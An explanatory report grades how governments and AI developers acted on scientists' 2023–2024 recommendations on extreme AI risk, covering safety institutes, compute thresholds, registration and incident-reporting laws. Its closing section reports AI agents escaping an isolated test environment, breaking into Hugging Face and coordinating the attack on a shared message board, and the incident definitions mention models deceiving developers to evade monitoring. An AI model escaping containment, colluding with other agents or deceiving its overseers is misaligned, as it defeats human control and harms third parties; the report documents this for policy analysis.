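# What governments and AI developers did with scientists' recommendations on extreme AI risk, 2023–2026

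## What the scientists recommended, and how adoption is judged

Since 2023, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have signed several joint statements about the dangers of AI, some only a sentence long. The most detailed, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", appeared in *Science* on 20 May 2024. In it, twenty-five researchers recommended what governments and AI companies should do about malicious use of AI, large-scale social harm, and systems that people can no longer control.

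### The 2024 paper

The paper's first two authors, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, are pioneers of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. The third is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's first winner of the Turing Award. The others include the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman, who died before the paper came out. Some authors also held government posts.

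The paper first appeared as a preprint, a draft posted before journal publication, titled *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). It came out on 24 October 2023, a week before ministers met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international AI safety summit. The final version followed one day before the second summit, in Seoul. The timing looks deliberate, because the University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, opened with the Seoul meeting and the complaint that leaders had made too little progress since Bletchley.

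Bengio and colleagues argued that governments had to prepare for dangerous AI systems before those systems existed, because laws and institutions take years to build. Nobody could say when AI would outperform people across many critical domains, but the researchers thought it might happen "within this decade or the next", and they noted that tech companies already had the cash to make their training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. The world needed decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, they wrote, and for AI "decades could be too long". By May 2024 they granted that governments had made a start, but still judged the response "incommensurate with the possibility of rapid, transformative progress".

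To win over people who expect slower progress, the scientists proposed that governments write policies now that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones" and relax if progress slows. A minister who doubts that powerful AI is close gives up little by agreeing to this. But a trigger works only if somebody notices that a model has reached the milestone, and the scientists counted this among the unsolved technical problems because developers find some capabilities only during training "or even well after deployment". To get around this, they proposed in 2024 to shift the burden of proof, so that developers would have to show that their systems are safe and regulators would not have to detect the danger themselves.

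### The recommendations

The researchers aimed their demands at frontier models, the few most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and asked regulators to spare small, predictable models and academic research. Legislators have mostly separated the two groups by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The threshold that recurs in American law is 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach it, and longer in practice because real chips run below their peak speed. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips and the days they ran. But the researchers cared about what a model can do, which training compute measures only indirectly.

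Their requests come to eleven. The last stands earlier in the paper than the rest, in its part on research.

1. Institutions. National bodies need "strong technical expertise and the authority to act swiftly", and far more money than governments planned to give them. The University of Oxford set the $10 million annual budget of the US AI Safety Institute beside the $6.7 billion of the Food and Drug Administration.
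2. Whistleblower protection. Regulators should make it mandatory, because much of what a government needs to know sits inside a few companies.
3. Incident reporting. Developers would have to tell regulators when something goes wrong.
4. Registration. Developers would file key information about frontier models and their datasets, and keep it current over the life of the model.
5. Monitoring of "model development and supercomputer usage", so that a government can see a large training run while it is under way.
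6. Access for outside auditors, on site and from the start of development. The auditors would be able to look inside the model and to fine-tune it, which means training it further. Fine-tuning matters because a model that politely refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out, and a little extra training can bring this to light. The capabilities to look for include self-replication, breaking into computer systems and making pandemic pathogens widely accessible.
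7. Safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, by which a developer shows that the risk from its system stays within acceptable limits. Aviation already works this way.
8. Liability. Developers and owners should answer in law for harms that "can be reasonably foreseen and prevented".
9. Readiness to license, restrict and halt. For exceptionally capable future systems, governments must be prepared to license development, limit the systems' autonomy in key social roles, and stop development or deployment "in response to worrying capabilities". They must also be ready to mandate access controls and security that can withstand state-backed hackers.
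10. If-then commitments. Until regulation arrives, companies should lay out "specific safety measures they will take if specific red-line capabilities are found", in detail and open to independent scrutiny.
11. Money for safety. Major tech companies and public funders should give "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to safety and ethical use.

A government meets the ninth item if it has the legal power to stop a model and the staff to use that power, even if it never does so. The eleventh is the only item with a number in it, but checking it still requires someone to decide what counts as safety research.

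Several recommendations became stronger between the October 2023 preprint and the final text of May 2024. The researchers first wanted regulators to have access to models "before deployment", and later wanted outside auditors to have access from the beginning. Readiness to "pause development" became readiness to halt both development and deployment. The final text also added safety cases, limits on autonomy and a call for much larger budgets. The one-third share and the if-then commitments hardly changed. The researchers dropped the statement that "no comparable governance frameworks are currently in place for AI", which was no longer true because President Joe Biden had since signed an executive order on AI and the European Union had agreed its AI Act. A policy supplement to the preprint, described in BetaKit's *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations*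 (2023), was more detailed and already contained the registry, the licences and the power to audit.

Some developers and commentators immediately objected to licensing, telling TIME that it would favour large companies, which can afford licences. Bengio called this a "completely false argument". The exemption for small models supports him somewhat, since most firms would never have to deal with the regulator. But a newcomer building a frontier model would have to pay for a licence as well as chips. Carrier Management (2023) reported that companies also complained of compliance costs and "disproportionate liability risks". Russell dismissed these objections, saying, "There are more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies."

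### The other statements

Most of the other joint statements make one request or no specific request. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose the pause if the laboratories would not. Two months later more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, kept it that short to unite experts who disagreed on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. The lack of specifics helped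 the statement win signatures from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but it also means that no one can later check whether a government did what the statement recommended.

The statements of 2025 called for different things. The Singapore Consensus, which came out of a meeting of researchers in that city, is a research agenda on how to build trustworthy systems, assess their risks, and keep control of them after release. In September the signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the agreement. In October the Future of Life Institute issued a new statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work) until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. This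 goes well beyond the 2024 paper, which recommended that governments be able to stop a system but did not ask them to stop one now. Chinese and Western scientists also issued joint statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

The newest statement comes closest to a sequel to the 2024 paper. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is about what happens if AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, so that years of progress fit into months. Seven of its twenty-two authors, including Hinton and Bengio, also wrote the 2024 paper. Three others have posts at OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the companies in question: Jakub Pachocki at OpenAI, Jack Clark at Anthropic, and Anton Korinek, who is affiliated with both Anthropic and the University of Virginia. Olson (2026) reported on the paper for Axios on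 28 September 2026, in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

Chan and colleagues want policymakers to prioritize finding out how far companies have automated their own research, finding ways to pace that automation, and preparing society for the consequences. They argue that companies use their strongest systems internally first, and that the mandatory reporting rules they cite (the California and New York laws and the EU's Code of Practice) either do not properly cover that use or do not specify which indicators a company must report. They suggest that independent auditors could evaluate systems before a company uses them internally, or could work inside the company, as resident inspectors do at US nuclear power plants. They also raise the option of limiting how far capabilities may increase within a given period.

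The recommendations are worded more mildly than in 2024. Policymakers "should consider" most of these measures, whereas the earlier group wrote that regulators should require them. The change may have been a concession to co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, or it may reflect a worry stated by Chan and colleagues that a badly designed brake could let a government slow every company except its favourite. They also observe that gains in training efficiency would let a developer reach a given capability with less compute. If they are right, a fixed compute threshold in law will miss more models each year.

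### Grades of adoption

A law, a company promise and a bill stuck in committee are all responses to the scientists, and they are not worth the same. Five grades keep them apart. The sixth recommendation, access for outside auditors from the start of development, shows how each would apply to the US federal government:

- *Binding as recommended*: Congress requires developers to admit outside auditors from the start of development.
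- *Binding but narrower*: the law requires something less, for example a test of the finished model, or the developer's own test results.
- *Voluntary*: the government invites developers to submit their models, or developers offer, and either side may decline.
- *Proposed only*: a member of Congress has introduced a bill, or an agency has published a draft rule, and it has gone no further.
- *No action*: none of the above.

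President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gets a grade of voluntary on outside testing. Under it, developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models*. Trump called off the signing of that draft after an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The final order also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance,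 or permitting requirement", so it does nothing for the ninth recommendation, on licensing.

A grade is marked "withdrawn" if the government or company later undoes the measure. For example, Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety-test results to the government. Its grade on auditor access was "binding but narrower", which became "binding but narrower, withdrawn" when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

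The grades cover the US federal government, the US states, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the developers. The report grades Chinese measures together, apart from the others. The states' grade is based on whichever state law goes furthest. A law counts as binding once it has passed, even if its duties start later. Developers acting on their own can be graded "voluntary" at best, because a company can rewrite its own promises.

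A government can do what the scientists recommended without having read them, so a match doesn't show why it acted. Biden signed the 2023 executive order six days after the preprint appeared, and the order's reporting duty overlaps with the preprint's recommendations. But the White House had announced in July that it was drafting such an order. The overlap still counts as uptake, meaning that a government did what the scientists recommended. Attribution, the claim that their statement helped to cause the action, needs separate evidence, such as a legislator who cites the paper or a provision that follows its wording.

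Eight instruments recur in the grading.

| Instrument | Date | Status | In one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (Biden) | October 2023 | Withdrawn: Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and their safety-test results |
| US Executive Order 14409 (Trump) | June 2026 | In force; participation is voluntary | Developers may give the government early access to their most capable models |
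| EU AI Act | 2024 | In force; duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025 | Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | July 2025 | Voluntary | Signatories can use it to show that they meet the Act's duties |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents; whistleblowers gain protection |
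| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safety frameworks and incident reports, much as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2025–2026 session | State measure; terms and status under the recommendations it touches | Illinois's counterpart to the California and New York laws |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | Voluntary; no court can enforce it | Six companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |

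## Government AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States began to meet the first recommendation in the first days of November 2023, when both announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test frontier models and study their risks. That was about a week after the preprint and more than six months before the final paper. So when Bengio and colleagues called for national institutions in May 2024, they were mostly asking for ones with more expertise, authority and money. They also wanted these institutions to be able to arrange international agreements, to keep countries from racing each other.

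### The United Kingdom

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that predates the preprint. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, and in June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). He wanted it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute still lists among its research areas whether AI systems can copy themselves, manipulate people or evade attempts to control them, although the new name suggested that it might drop its work on systems that escape human control.

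Of the paper's three criteria, Britain has done best on expertise. The institute has more than 100 technical staff. Its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, its interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Bengio sits on its advisory board. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, told Parliament in July that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models (DSIT, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government on lower pay than companies offer. In three years, Britain built a good deal of the "immense expertise needed" to test models, which the scientists had doubted governments could build quickly.

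The institute's funding has also grown. The 2025 Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years ahead, gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year. At that rate, £240 million would last a little over three and a half years, so both figures probably describe the same money. In October 2026, after a summer of security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the government promised a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, had lobbied for the increase and called it "a welcome win" in its *Budget Bytes* (2026).

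But the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. It depends on the goodwill of companies that answer mainly to Washington, and in September 2026 that arrangement looked shaky. The press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was over. The institute disclosed in a letter that Anthropic had not given anyone outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others and conceded that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

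The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up this weakness in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of powers of access and of a "power to stop". The MPs want an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the institute, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers would decide how much risk to accept, the institute would supply the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. This would let the institute stay on good terms with developers because it would not be the one punishing them, but a second body would have to act before a bad test result led to an order to stop.

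Narayan said in August that the government would consider binding rules if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. By October the government was "examining stronger legal protections", in the words of WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government still had no bill before Parliament when the committee reported.

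The institute also has financial ties to the companies it tests. OpenAI and Microsoft help fund its Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems behave as intended. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) lists a Google DeepMind scientist on the project's advisory board. The money supports outside research, not the testing itself, so the institute's dependence on companies for access is more serious than these financial ties.

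### The United States

The American institute opened inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards but does not regulate companies. The institute had partnerships with more than 200 universities, companies and allies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

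Observers disagreed about how much had changed. FedScoop, in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, judged the main role to be "more or less the same", because the centre would go on evaluating models and making voluntary agreements with companies. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, objected that the centre now served as industry's main point of contact, whereas the old institute also had a mission to work with academics and civil society. The two accounts are compatible, since testing continued but fewer outsiders had a say in it.

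In April 2026 the White House asked the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days into the job. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out Trump's new executive order. The White House also had the centre take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The centre kept testing models in private. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

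Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). By 12 October, CAISI had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) on 8 November that the centre received $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's funding, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a similar account from the news site The Information, in which three senior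 officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office.

A White House official defended the plan to The Information by citing poor coordination with the Commerce Department. This argument has some merit, because a body without legal powers can only get a dangerous model stopped by persuading someone who has them, and those people are closer to the president than to NIST. Supporters also told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The British institute has similarly close ties to the head of government. Its chief technology officer is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and it advertises its "backing from No. 10".

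Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, added that the administration is treating model safety as a national-security matter, which favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. If The Information's account is right, the critics' case is stronger, because Cairncross, one of the two men who would receive the staff's reports, told the centre to stop publishing. Outsiders can no longer see whether officials ignore the American centre's findings, as they can with the British institute, which publishes much of what it finds.

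So far the evidence favours the critics. Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months before the October report. Since then the centre has lost a director and stopped publishing, and its budget has not grown. The funding argument could still prove correct, since Congress sets budgets only once a year.

In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, though it wouldn't stop a president from pressuring the staff. A second bill, introduced in November by Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would make government review of the most powerful models mandatory. The Commerce Department would write the rules, but the National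 Security Agency (NSA) would do the reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the bill passed in that form, the government would gain the authority the scientists asked for, but CAISSI might gain little.

### The European Union and the international network

The European Union, by contrast, wrote the powers first. The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024 to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents from developers and test models itself, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither the British nor the American body has comparable powers. It is less clear that the office can act quickly, because it must consult a board of national representatives before it tests a model. Its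 technical expertise is also harder to judge. The Commission has said the office has more than 125 staff, but that number includes lawyers, economists and administrators, and some of the staff work on promoting European AI rather than regulating it.

Governments quickly formed the international partnerships that the scientists wanted. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and that November an international network of AI safety institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten countries besides Britain, many of which had British help.

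The network has survived as a place to compare testing methods. Its members ran joint tests of the same models to see whether their results agreed. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from this name as well, and made Britain the coordinator. Members are not obliged to share models or test results. When British access came into doubt in September 2026, the British government had to settle the matter directly with the US government and the companies. The American member has been under instructions since 2025 to resist foreign regulation, which leaves little room for the kind of agreement Bengio and colleagues had in mind.

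### The institutes' budgets beside one developer's

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). That is about $20 million a day, so CAISSI's annual budget would cover twelve hours of Anthropic's spending.

The British institute is the best-funded agency of its kind in the world, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Its £66 million budget is about $89 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (£120 million to $161 million), or four and a half days of Anthropic's spending. At that rate, the American budget is closer to one-ninth of the British one than one-eighth. The British institute also has priority access to publicly funded supercomputers, so its resources exceed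 its budget.

Some of Anthropic's $7.33 billion in spending went on serving customers. Even if only a quarter went on research, Anthropic would have outspent the American centre by about 180 to 1 and the British institute by about 20 to 1. Anthropic is one of several developers that the institutes have to keep up with.

Testing AI systems takes less money than building them, so these ratios shouldn't be expected to come near 1 to 1. The scientists wanted governments to spend far more than they had planned in 2024. The American institute's budget is still $10 million, the same as that year, but Britain has done better. If it spreads the extra £120 million over three years, its institute's budget will rise to about £106 million a year, roughly 14 times the American one.

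### Why the institutes came before the powers

A government can announce an AI safety institute quickly, using money it already has, and a summit gives it a deadline. Hiring experts takes longer because they have to be recruited from companies that pay more. Legal authority takes longest because a legislature has to approve it over the objections of those who would have to comply. Voluntary access also made legislation seem less urgent, because governments already saw most new models early and would need a legal right to do so only if a company or a foreign government refused.

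A government can change a body without passing a law if it set the body up without one. The American body has had three names in three years, and the White House removed a director and silenced the centre without a vote in Congress. Europe's AI Office was slower to start, but removing its powers would require amending the AI Act.

### Grades

The United Kingdom and the US federal government are both graded "voluntary", though their institutes are rather different. The federal grade is not marked "withdrawn" because the centre still tests models; publishing is all it has stopped. The European Union is graded "binding but narrower" because the AI Office has real powers, but it is unclear whether its technical staff and funding are close to what the scientists asked for. The states are also graded "binding but narrower" because New York's RAISE Act creates an oversight office in the state's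 Department of Financial Services, though its duties fall far short of those in the paper. Developers have no grade here because companies cannot create national institutions.

| Government | Expertise | Authority | Funding | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Weakened by departures; no permanent head | None; developers take part by choice | $10 million a year, as in 2024 | Voluntary |
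| US states | New York's office has yet to prove itself | New York law, from January 2027 | Too early to judge | Binding but narrower |
| European Union | More than 125 staff of all professions | Can demand documents, test models and impose fines | Part of the Commission's budget | Binding but narrower |
| United Kingdom | More than 100 technical staff | None; developers take part by choice | £66 million a year, plus £120 million promised | Voluntary |

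## Registration, compute reporting and incident reporting

An institute that relies on voluntary testing sees only the models that companies choose to show it. Bengio and colleagues wanted registration, monitoring and incident reporting so that governments would know about every frontier model, including those still in training. They also warned that governments should do more than require companies to report the results of "voluntary or underspecified" tests shortly before release.

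Western governments have since adopted parts of all three duties. But an American developer can still train a frontier model without telling any American official, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI lost control of hundreds of its agents without triggering its home state's incident-reporting law.

### Registration and compute

The US federal government adopted much of this recommendation in October 2023 and dropped it fifteen months later. Biden's executive order covered any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. These companies had to keep the government informed about the training run, the security around it, and who held the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run the model. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to do dangerous things. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as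 DNA, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP.

The order covered computing clusters as well as models. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The rule applied to clusters whose chips sat in one data centre, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second together. That is about 100,000 chips at 10^15 operations a second each. No later American rule has come as close to the monitoring of "supercomputer usage" that the scientists wanted, although owners did not have to report what their clusters were running.

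In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make this reporting routine. Companies would have reported each quarter on any training run or cluster above the thresholds that was under way or planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer. Commerce expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. The department had not issued a final version when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the proposal went no further.

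The order rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents collect information from industry. Republican critics objected that Congress had not written the law to supervise software companies. Neither the reporting duty nor the American institute had its own statute, so the next president could end either one.

Trump's order of June 2026 did not restore the duty to report, even for developers whose models cross the order's own threshold. The order selects models by what they can do, as the scientists might have preferred, but the test is classified. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview with lawyers at Cravath, Swaine & Moore, warns that developers may have little idea where the threshold lies.

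The European Union has the strongest notification duty among Western governments. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that the model will reach it. Because developers plan their compute in advance, the two weeks can begin before training does. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines confirm this and say that developers should estimate the total before a large run. A developer can argue that its model does not carry systemic risk despite its size, but it has to notify first. The threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it also covers many models that no US state law does.

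European law also comes closest to the scientists' recommendation on data sets. Developers must publish a summary of their training content and keep technical documentation, including details of the data and compute, which the AI Office can demand. This is weaker than the registration the scientists described, because the public summary is general and the office sees the details only if it asks. The EU AI Act applies to models placed on the EU market, but it is uncertain whether it covers models that a company uses only internally, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group.

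California's SB 53 sets a compute threshold but doesn't require companies that cross it to register with the state or notify it. The law applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). In late January 2026, four weeks after the law took effect, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named only two companies publicly known to have crossed the threshold, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was known to meet the revenue test as well. Other large developers may well have crossed the threshold without publishing their compute figures.

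New York has gone a little further. WXXI News reported in October that developers must register with the state from November 2026, before the rest of the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. They will also each pay a proportional share of the new oversight office's costs. But New York registers only companies, so a registered developer can start a new training run without telling the state.

No Western government routinely monitors supercomputers. In early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to check the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained very large models, but never finalised it. In November 2026 advisers to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI,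 Anthropic releases*. If the legislature agrees, California will be the first American government since 2025 to ask companies how they use their compute.

### One training run under each set of rules

To see how much of this a government would learn, and when, suppose a Californian company with more than $500 million in revenue plans to train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It intends to sell the model in Europe, New York and Illinois, and it has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Its 150,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second, but in practice they run at a third of that speed. Together they perform 5 × 10^19 operations a second, so the run takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

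The company approves the plan on 4 January 2027 and starts training on 1 February. The training run passes the European threshold after 2 × 10^5 seconds, on 3 February, and the American threshold after 2 × 10^6 seconds, on 24 February. Training ends on 28 May, and the company releases the model on 1 September.

| Rules | Before training | During training | Around release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order with the proposed rule (no longer in prospect) | Lists the run in a filing due in October 2026; reports the cluster's location and power | Updates the Commerce Department every quarter | Reports red-teaming results |
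| Trump's 2026 order | Nothing | Nothing | May offer the government early access |
| EU AI Act and Code | Notifies the Commission by 18 January | Keeps documentation that the AI Office can demand | Sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks; publishes a summary of the training data |
| California | Nothing about the run | Sends the state quarterly summaries of any risk assessments of its internal use of models | Publishes a transparency report |
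| New York | Registers the company | Nothing about the run | Publishes safety information |
| Illinois | Nothing about the run | Nothing about the run | Publishes safety information; undergoes yearly audits from 2028 |
| United Kingdom | Nothing | Nothing | May offer the institute access |

The Commission would know about the run two weeks beforehand. American officials would have no right to hear of it until after it ended, unless something went wrong before then. Under Biden's order and the proposed rule, the Commerce Department would have known of it roughly three and a half months before it began. Advance notice matters because the scientists wanted auditors to work with a model from the start of development, and a government can only send auditors to a training run it knows about.

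The table also depends on whether the company plans to sell the model in the EU. If it kept the model for its own researchers and never sold it, its duty to notify the European Commission would also be open to dispute. Some legal scholars argue that a developer must comply from the start of development if it intends to sell the model in the EU, but that argument doesn't apply to a model it never intends to sell.

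### What counts as an incident

The scientists' request on incidents was only two words long, "incident reporting", and it left lawmakers to decide what an incident is. SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
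- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California's SB 53 reserves the word "catastrophic" for incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. According to ETO's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a model evading its developer's control can qualify, but only if the harm could reach that scale. The law therefore covers the scientists' main worry, but a developer could stay under the threshold until the damage was very large.

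Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell law enforcement or a public safety agency. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The report includes the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain" description. The developer may amend the report later but doesn't have to, and the law doesn't let Cal OES order a technical investigation, according to LawAI's analysis. Cal OES can share reports with the legislature and the federal government, but not with other developers whose models might fail in the same way.

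New York requires developers to report an incident to the office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. Illinois, which passed SB 315 in mid-2026, put its emergency management agency in charge. The accounting firm KPMG gives much the same definition of an incident for all three states and thinks the overlap could make these laws a "de facto" national standard. The states would then also share the gaps in that definition.

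The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice agree to file a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. They must also send follow-up reports, which California leaves optional.

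But the Act's definition of a serious incident comes from its rules on AI systems, meaning finished products such as a diagnostic tool. European legislators added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared and never adapted the definition. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" appears to mean physical things, so on a literal reading, a model that breaks into a company's servers and copies everything on them has not caused a serious incident. The Commission tried to fix this with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches. The guidelines and the Code do not bind companies or courts, although the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

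### The rules against the incidents of 2026

The first real cases for these definitions arose in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally prevent it. The test used agents, AI systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, in an isolated environment. The agents found an unknown flaw in the one internal service that could fetch software from outside, moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the campaign involved more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours. About 1,200 agents found a message board that some of them were using to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack.

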